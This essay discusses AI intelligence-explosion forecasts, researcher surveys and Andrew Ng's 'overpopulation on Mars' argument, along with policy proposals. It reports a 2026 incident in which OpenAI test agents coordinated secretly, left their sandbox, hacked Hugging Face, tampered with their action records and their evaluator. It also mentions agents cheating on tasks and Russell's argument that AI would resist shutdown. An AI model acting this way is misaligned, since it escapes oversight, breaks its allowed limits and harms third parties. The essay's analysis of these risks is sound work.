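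Christiano (2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) says in a transcript of his November lectures that any number for the chance of an AI takeover is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable events from which to calculate it. He puts the chance at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. His one-in-three estimate for superintelligence within a year is also best read as one well-informed person's opinion.

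### What 25 researchers said in interviews

Interviews are better than surveys for finding out why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, more than a year before METR's report, and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

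Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many reasoned that it would speed up every other danger, and 17 worried that people and institutions wouldn't be able to keep up.

It is harder to say how many expected an explosion. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 said automated research could lead to one. The study's own wording is weaker, saying that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as a natural result of automated research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the 25 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

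People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that only new concepts would overcome. One PhD student argued that current language models couldn't come up with the ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, which he described as an enormous search through possible settings.

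The two groups also work in different environments. Everyone from the leading companies said their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement. A PhD student said that people in academia who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher said that people inside the labs had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that companies depend on investors, so they have reason to exaggerate.

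The study is good evidence of how researchers reason, but not of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and most of the others through papers and workshops on related subjects. The group therefore probably took the idea more seriously than AI researchers in general do. One author identified the interview themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

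Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use. This was already partly true in November 2026, when METR's estimate relied on Anthropic models that the public had never seen. Forecasters without such access have to work from older models, which can make their forecasts less useful.

### Predictions that came too early

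In 1965, Good thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, though his argument about what such a machine could do may still be right. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his prediction could still come true.

Some older forecasts gave later dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The 2042 date from AI Impacts falls within that range, but respondents to its surveys had given 2061 in 2016, eight years before they gave 2042.

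Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that by early 2026, the things they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July, they raised this to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

A comment on the blog Second Thoughts points out that the 65% consists mainly of benchmark scores, data centre construction and similar measures. The scenario's creators estimated that the uplift from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that the leading companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the predicted level, was now above it. Higher revenue supports the scenario as a business forecast, but the path to an intelligence explosion depends much more on uplift.

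By November, the group thought that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have become much more useful to researchers within a few months, as staff at Anthropic say, but the early estimate could also have been too low, or METR's too high. Until another measurement confirms the change, it is too early to call *AI 2027* refuted or vindicated.

Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes that prediction precise enough to test and concludes that it is unlikely to come true. Unlike most forecasts in this debate, Anthropic's will be proved right or wrong within months.

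### Predictions that came too late

Over the 18 months to October 2026, forecasters more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that anyone who expected the company leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

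He includes his own forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In August 2025, he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April.

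The largest error concerned unsolved mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians could take years to confirm it. The same survey's forecast for machines that can do every task was 2042, 12 years earlier, even though solving such problems is one of those tasks. Each researcher answered only some of the questions, but the inconsistency is still a reason not to put much weight on either date.

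Specialists who follow AI closely made similar mistakes. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster admits he misjudged how well AI would do on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times.

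These errors suggest that the slower panels' dates are too late, but they don't show by how much. Many of the forecasts Todd checked concern benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks a computer can mark. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Naam argues that on real research tasks at OpenAI, AI has improved much more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. A forecaster could therefore have been far too cautious about mathematics and still be right that AI won't run a laboratory alone for many years.

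Eighteen months is also a short and unusual period. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, which made everyone who had hedged look too slow, though the same caution would have looked wise if that trend had ended.

### Who gets asked, and what they gain

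AI Impacts invites people who publish at major conferences to take its surveys, and only 10% of them answered in December 2024. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such conferences. These researchers have the best view of the newest systems, and the interviews suggest they are also less likely to see major obstacles, so underrepresenting them probably makes the survey's dates later. In the 2023 survey, authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, although seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes.

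The people who predict the earliest dates are not a random sample either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community of nonprofits whose members often know one another. Christiano, for example, is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra. Their agreement may therefore not be independent confirmation, especially when they all rely on one report whose main evidence is secret. People who expect an explosion are also more likely to choose a career in forecasting or preventing one.

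Mother Jones reports that even in AI safety, most people think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The most alarming quotations, read alone, could give the mistaken impression that everyone in the field expects superintelligence in 2027.

Forecasters have different motives. A company that says its AI will soon do all its research may attract both investors and regulators. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI development down, and a near date makes that seem more urgent. Academics can lose their colleagues' respect by taking the idea seriously, while superforecasters have little to gain either way. Yet in Todd's comparison, company leaders came closer to what happened than superforecasters did, even though the leaders had the most obvious reason to exaggerate.

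## Is worrying about it now like worrying about overpopulation on Mars?

Andrew Ng's comparison made more sense in February 2015, when he first drew it, than in November 2026. In 2015 he thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. By late 2026, some specialists expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, and even panels that expected slower progress thought it would outperform most professionals by about 2050. Another part of his argument, which isn't about timing, has held up better.

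### From evil machines to science fiction

Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told the news site Fusion that he didn't work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars one day, he said, and pollution there might kill some of them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought AI's effect on jobs was a bigger worry. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reproduces the interview.

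Ng's wording changed as he repeated the comparison. At a conference in March 2016, he said that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", and added that he didn't object to committees studying the subject but didn't want to be on one (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In a Quora answer from his Baidu years, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he referred instead to "AI evil superintelligence" and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In a talk at Stanford in March 2017, he used the phrase "evil AI killer robots" and said there was no clear path to AI becoming sentient (Lynch, 2017).

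An intelligence explosion doesn't require evil or sentient machines, and one could be dangerous if the AI competently pursued the wrong goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng by name in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and adapted a chapter of it as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argues that even a machine with no wish to live would resist being switched off, because it can't reach its objective while it is off.

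Ng's timeline has since shortened. In early 2026, Briefly ran the headline *Andrew Ng says AGI is decades away*, referring to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. His opinion of the warnings has changed little. In September 2026, he told Bloomberg TV that fears of human extinction were closer to science fiction than to science, according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, though he accepted that AI brings real risks, including in cybersecurity.

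With the word "evil" removed, the Mars remark combines four claims:

- Dangerous AI is very far away.
- People haven't yet taken the earlier steps that would lead to it.
- Nobody can do useful work on the danger now.
- Worrying about it draws attention away from nearer harms, such as job losses.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), calls this outlook techno-scepticism, the view that superhuman AI is so hard to build that it won't arrive for hundreds of years, so it is silly to worry now. This view depends almost entirely on the first claim. If superhuman AI may be only decades away, the other three claims need separate support.

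### One in ten million

In 2015, Ng expected human-level AI to take a long time because machines learned so inefficiently. Translation systems had been trained on more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Models still learn much less efficiently than people, but AI has become very good at mathematics and programming anyway, so inefficient learning was weaker evidence that human-level AI was far off than it seemed.

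In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he gave to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Ng later estimated the chance of one scenario for human extinction within a century at 1 in 10 million. He got this figure by multiplying the odds of three steps. A leading AI system would have to adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity (1 in 1,000), other leading systems would have to fail to notice or stop it (1 in 100), and the first system would have to gain the means to kill everyone (1 in 100).

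Breaking the problem into steps is sensible, and Ng said the figures were only meant to illustrate the method. But errors multiply too, so if each of his three guesses is ten times too low, the correct answer is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher than his. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction, so it can't show that the total risk is small.

An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on the second step. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They all belonged to one company, so a rival's system might still have raised the alarm. But when many agents are copies of similar models, whatever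 makes one misbehave may well make others misbehave too. If the chance of the second step were 1 in 2, Ng's answer would rise to 1 in 200,000.

At the other extreme, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. His figure is more than a million times Ng's, for a period one-tenth as long. Like Christiano's estimates, both numbers are personal opinions, and the size of the gap between them is a reason to distrust them.

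Ng also told the Senate forum that most arguments that AI could cause human extinction amount to "it could happen", and that nobody can prove it won't. He added that he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. He is right that a possibility alone isn't a reason to act, since people can imagine far more disasters than they have money to prepare for. But there is more evidence for the steps that could lead to an AI disaster. Nobody has found any aliens, whereas companies are openly trying to automate AI research, and their agents have already done damaging things that nobody asked for.

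### Has anyone landed yet?

When Ng wrote that people hadn't even landed on Mars, nearly all the money in AI came from supervised learning, in which people label examples for a machine to imitate. By autumn 2026, AI was writing most of its developers' code. According to Chan and colleagues, those developers were investing a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined.

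Russell thinks the analogy is wrong. It appeals to the intuition that nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars, but governments and companies were already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He suggests comparing AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. TIME describes another comparison from his book, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an out-of-office reply.

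Russell's version of the analogy exaggerates in the other direction, at least for 2026, because the leading companies already employ people to think about what happens on arrival. But they haven't solved the problem. Chan and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and that recent models have become harder to oversee.

Ng, however, told a conference in New Delhi in October that the Hugging Face attack showed "engineering problems to be solved", and credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents much more seriously afterwards, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter also blame poor security governance at OpenAI and see no sign of an emerging superintelligence. They are probably right about the cause.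 But the early stages of a loss of control would also look like an engineering failure, so this explanation doesn't make the incident irrelevant.

Ng compared AI to aeroplanes, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. This approach seems right for current AI systems. It works for aeroplanes because a crash leaves investigators alive to study it and time to change the next design. Commenters in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of the 2015 interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), argued over a similar comparison with fire. One pointed out that people got burnt and learned to use fire anyway. Another replied that on a planet covered in dry forest, it would be worth a huge effort to keep the first fire from spreading. Repeated repair is a good way to make AI safe as long as failures stay local and new designs don't arrive faster than the fixes.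 An intelligence explosion would threaten both conditions.

### When it is reasonable to wait

Russell also argues that work should start now even if AI is far away. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because it would be impossible to know in advance how long that would take. If AGI is "decades away", as Ng now thinks, it could easily arrive by 2069.

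The asteroid is an easier case than AI, though, because astronomers could calculate the date of the impact and would know what they had to deflect. With AI, both the date and the nature of the problem are uncertain, so it is less obvious that people should start preparing at once.

Suppose that preparation takes ten years and is useless until complete, and that there is a 10% chance of superhuman AI arriving within those ten years. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 1% a year, and the median arrival date is 66 years away. Most forecasts from 2026 give a much earlier date.

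| When preparation starts | How long it takes | Chance that AI arrives before it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 years | 10% |
| In 1 year | 10 years | 10.9% |
| In 5 years | 10 years | 14.6% |
| In 10 years | 10 years | 19% |
| In 5 years | 4 years | 9% |

Starting now doesn't eliminate the first 10%, because in those cases AI arrives before anyone could have finished preparing, though starting now still helps if partial preparation is useful. An early start does avoid the additional risk from waiting, which is 4.6 percentage points for a five-year delay. If an unprepared arrival led to catastrophe one time in ten, that delay would add about a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe. So someone can believe that AI is probably more than sixty years away and still have a good reason to start preparing now.

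Waiting does no harm if the danger is certain to be remote. If superhuman AI can't arrive for a century, people could start preparing in eighty years and still finish in time. Ng's 2015 conclusion would follow if he could be certain of this, but he said he didn't know whether superhuman AI would take hundreds of years or thousands. A commenter in the discussion of his interview described MIRI's position as the claim that people shouldn't be confident they have all the time they need, even if they don't expect AI soon.

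The last row shows another good reason to wait. If researchers learn enough in five years that the work then takes four years instead of ten, they finish a year sooner than if they had started now. In general, waiting makes people ready sooner when each year of delay shortens the work by more than a year.

### Preparing for the wrong machine

Ng's remark still has force here. He said in 2015 that he didn't know how to work productively on the danger, and one of the commenters pointed out that seeing no fruitful open problem was a separate objection from thinking the danger was far off. People who start early have to guess what the dangerous system will be like. Ng was hoping for a breakthrough beyond supervised learning and wrote that nobody could predict when one would come. Anyone who had spent that year designing detailed safeguards for the image classifiers and translation systems of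 the time would probably have had to discard much of the work.

Russell's own proposals show that early work can last if it identifies the general problem, even when some details are wrong. In 2019 he wanted researchers to replace what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it as well as it can. Current language models don't fit that description very well, since they first learn to imitate text, and nobody writes down their goals as a single formula. But his underlying worry was that a machine would pursue the objective it had instead of the one people meant, as agents do when they cheat on their tasks. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them.

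By 2026 researchers had much better material to work with. In an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, the same research would have been far less productive in 2015, which partly vindicates Ng's decision not to do it then but is also a reason to do it now.

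Research on supervising AI could still be aimed at the wrong design. If LeCun is right that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, methods for supervising them may not work on whatever replaces them. An intelligence explosion would make this worse, because the design might change several times while people were still studying the first version.

### Does the worry crowd out other problems?

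Ng has complained that these fears are a distraction since he first made the Mars comparison. In the Quora answer, he wrote that fears of killer AI were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". In his Senate statement, he said that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI, and that some students avoid the field because they don't want to contribute to human extinction.

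Others make the same complaint from a different political direction. Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that AI doesn't need superintelligence to cause serious policy problems, since existing systems already make disinformation easier to produce. In UW Tech Policy Lab (2026), the linguist Emily Bender says that AI companies' frightening claims fit a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power that distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. An essay in the magazine *Noema*, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, gives the example of Amazon warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates.

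Attention is limited, so the complaint is plausible, but none of these critics measures how much attention the warnings take from other subjects. European law at least covers both. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, points out that one paragraph of the EU AI Act lists cyberattacks, disinformation and major accidents alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves. The two kinds of harm also overlap, because an intelligence explosion would disrupt jobs over a much shorter time.

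Ng's view of which harm deserves attention has shifted. In 2017 he said that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash job displacement, which he considered the more serious issue. In New Delhi in 2026, he said that businesses hype fears of both job losses and the end of the world for publicity.

Ng thinks AI companies warn of extinction to look powerful to investors and to get governments to restrict the free models that compete with theirs. The investor Steve Eisman agrees, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, and says AI companies are trying to "manufacture a crisis". Ng called the warnings of September 2026 a wave of PR. They followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Constantin's outlet found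 that the posts that followed were imitation, not a coordinated campaign.

Companies do have these incentives, and it makes sense to suspect a warning that would also block a competitor. But Russell was a university professor when he gave his warning, and most of Chan's co-authors don't work for AI companies. Some people who dismiss the danger also have money at stake. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called talk of the singularity and of conscious AI speculative and "made up", and a slowdown in AI development would presumably hurt Nvidia's sales. We can't judge how likely an intelligence explosion is from either side's motives.

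### What people propose to do now

After Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do about the danger. Chan and colleagues gave a detailed answer the same month. They want governments to find out how far AI research is automated, develop ways of slowing or steering it, and prepare society for the results.

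To find out, governments would require companies to report information such as what share of research contributions AI makes, how fast algorithms are improving, and any incidents involving internal systems. Independent evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants. To slow or steer research, governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, arrange ways to pause specific work in a data centre, and require isolated networks for some tests. Preparing society includes writing emergency plans, strengthening checks on government power and funding medical countermeasures.

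People who worry about this now have a good argument for doing some of the preparation in advance. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one by one. Defences that depend on physical work have to be started before the threat appears. Laws also need an early start because governments act slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

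Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

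These measures differ in how much they depend on guessing the right design.

| Preparation | Proposed by | Does it depend on how future AI works? | Use if no explosion happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on how much research AI does | Chan and colleagues | Hardly | Shows governments how fast AI is progressing |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Amodei; Chan and colleagues | Partly | Checks companies' claims about safety |
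| Isolated networks for research agents | Chan and colleagues | Partly | Helps contain agents like those that attacked Hugging Face |
| Emergency plans and medical countermeasures | Chan and colleagues | Hardly | Helps in other emergencies, including pandemics |
| Slower development | Amodei | Hardly | Gives time to study current models, but delays new medicines and other benefits |

The wrong-design objection is therefore weak against reporting and emergency plans, which are also fairly cheap. It matters more for technical safeguards. Slowing down is the most expensive item on the list, and the case for it depends much more on how likely an explosion is. A cheaper middle course is to prepare the means to slow down without yet using them. Anthropic asked for this in June, saying the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Transformer's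 *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Ng is less opposed to preparation than the Mars remark suggests. In 2023 he asked Congress to fund government agencies to work out realistic scenarios for AI catastrophes and estimate their probability, and he wanted large AI companies to be more transparent. The first of Chan and colleagues' three aims is close to this. His larger disagreement is about what governments should regulate. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a weapon, and says governments should regulate the products rather than the motor.

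That approach works for medical devices and self-driving cars, but it doesn't cover research inside a laboratory, where an intelligence explosion would start. A laboratory can use AI to build better AI for months without selling anything, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't part of a product either. Ng could reply that automated research is itself a risky application, but he would then have to accept rules for what happens inside the laboratory.

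He makes a stronger point when he warns that burdensome rules could "pull up the ladder" behind the largest companies. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest requirements mainly to companies at the frontier of automated research, which would spare most newcomers. They concede that a government could still abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite.

Huang opposes any new rules, saying that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one" and that companies can move fast and pause when a system isn't safe. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to be careful. But a company that pauses alone may fall behind one that doesn't, and liability applies only after the damage is done. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars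 of damage, more than most companies could pay.

Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends on the choices of developers and governments, rather than being a fixed probability like a roll of dice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careless developers could make things much worse, but thinks Amodei merely asserts that careful ones can make the risk very small. He adds that Anthropic, by racing, encourages others to race.

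### If progress stays steady

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, argued in November 2026 that people pay too much attention to the intelligence explosion. If one is possible, he expects it to happen whatever anyone does. Halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, say, or from 2032 to 2037, and he doesn't think governments could stop progress completely. Once the explosion began, he thinks research on controlling AI would immediately fall behind.

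Smith is too quick to dismiss the extra years, because they would come before the explosion, when people could still use them to prepare. In the example above, halving the pace would cut the chance of AI arriving within ten years from 10% to about 5%. That would help a great deal if preparation works, but very little if Smith is right to expect that no amount of it can make an explosion safe.

His better argument is that many of the same dangers would arise if AI surpassed people without an intelligence explosion. AI has improved rapidly at mathematics since 2023, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years if progress continues at its current rate. So a person who finds recursive self-improvement far-fetched can't conclude from this that there is nothing to prepare for.

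Someone can reject the idea of superintelligence and still want action now. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls it a fairy tale, but argued in September 2026 that the companies chasing it run reckless experiments and seem incapable of reforming themselves. He wants outsiders to intervene because of how the companies are pursuing superintelligence, whether or not they achieve it.
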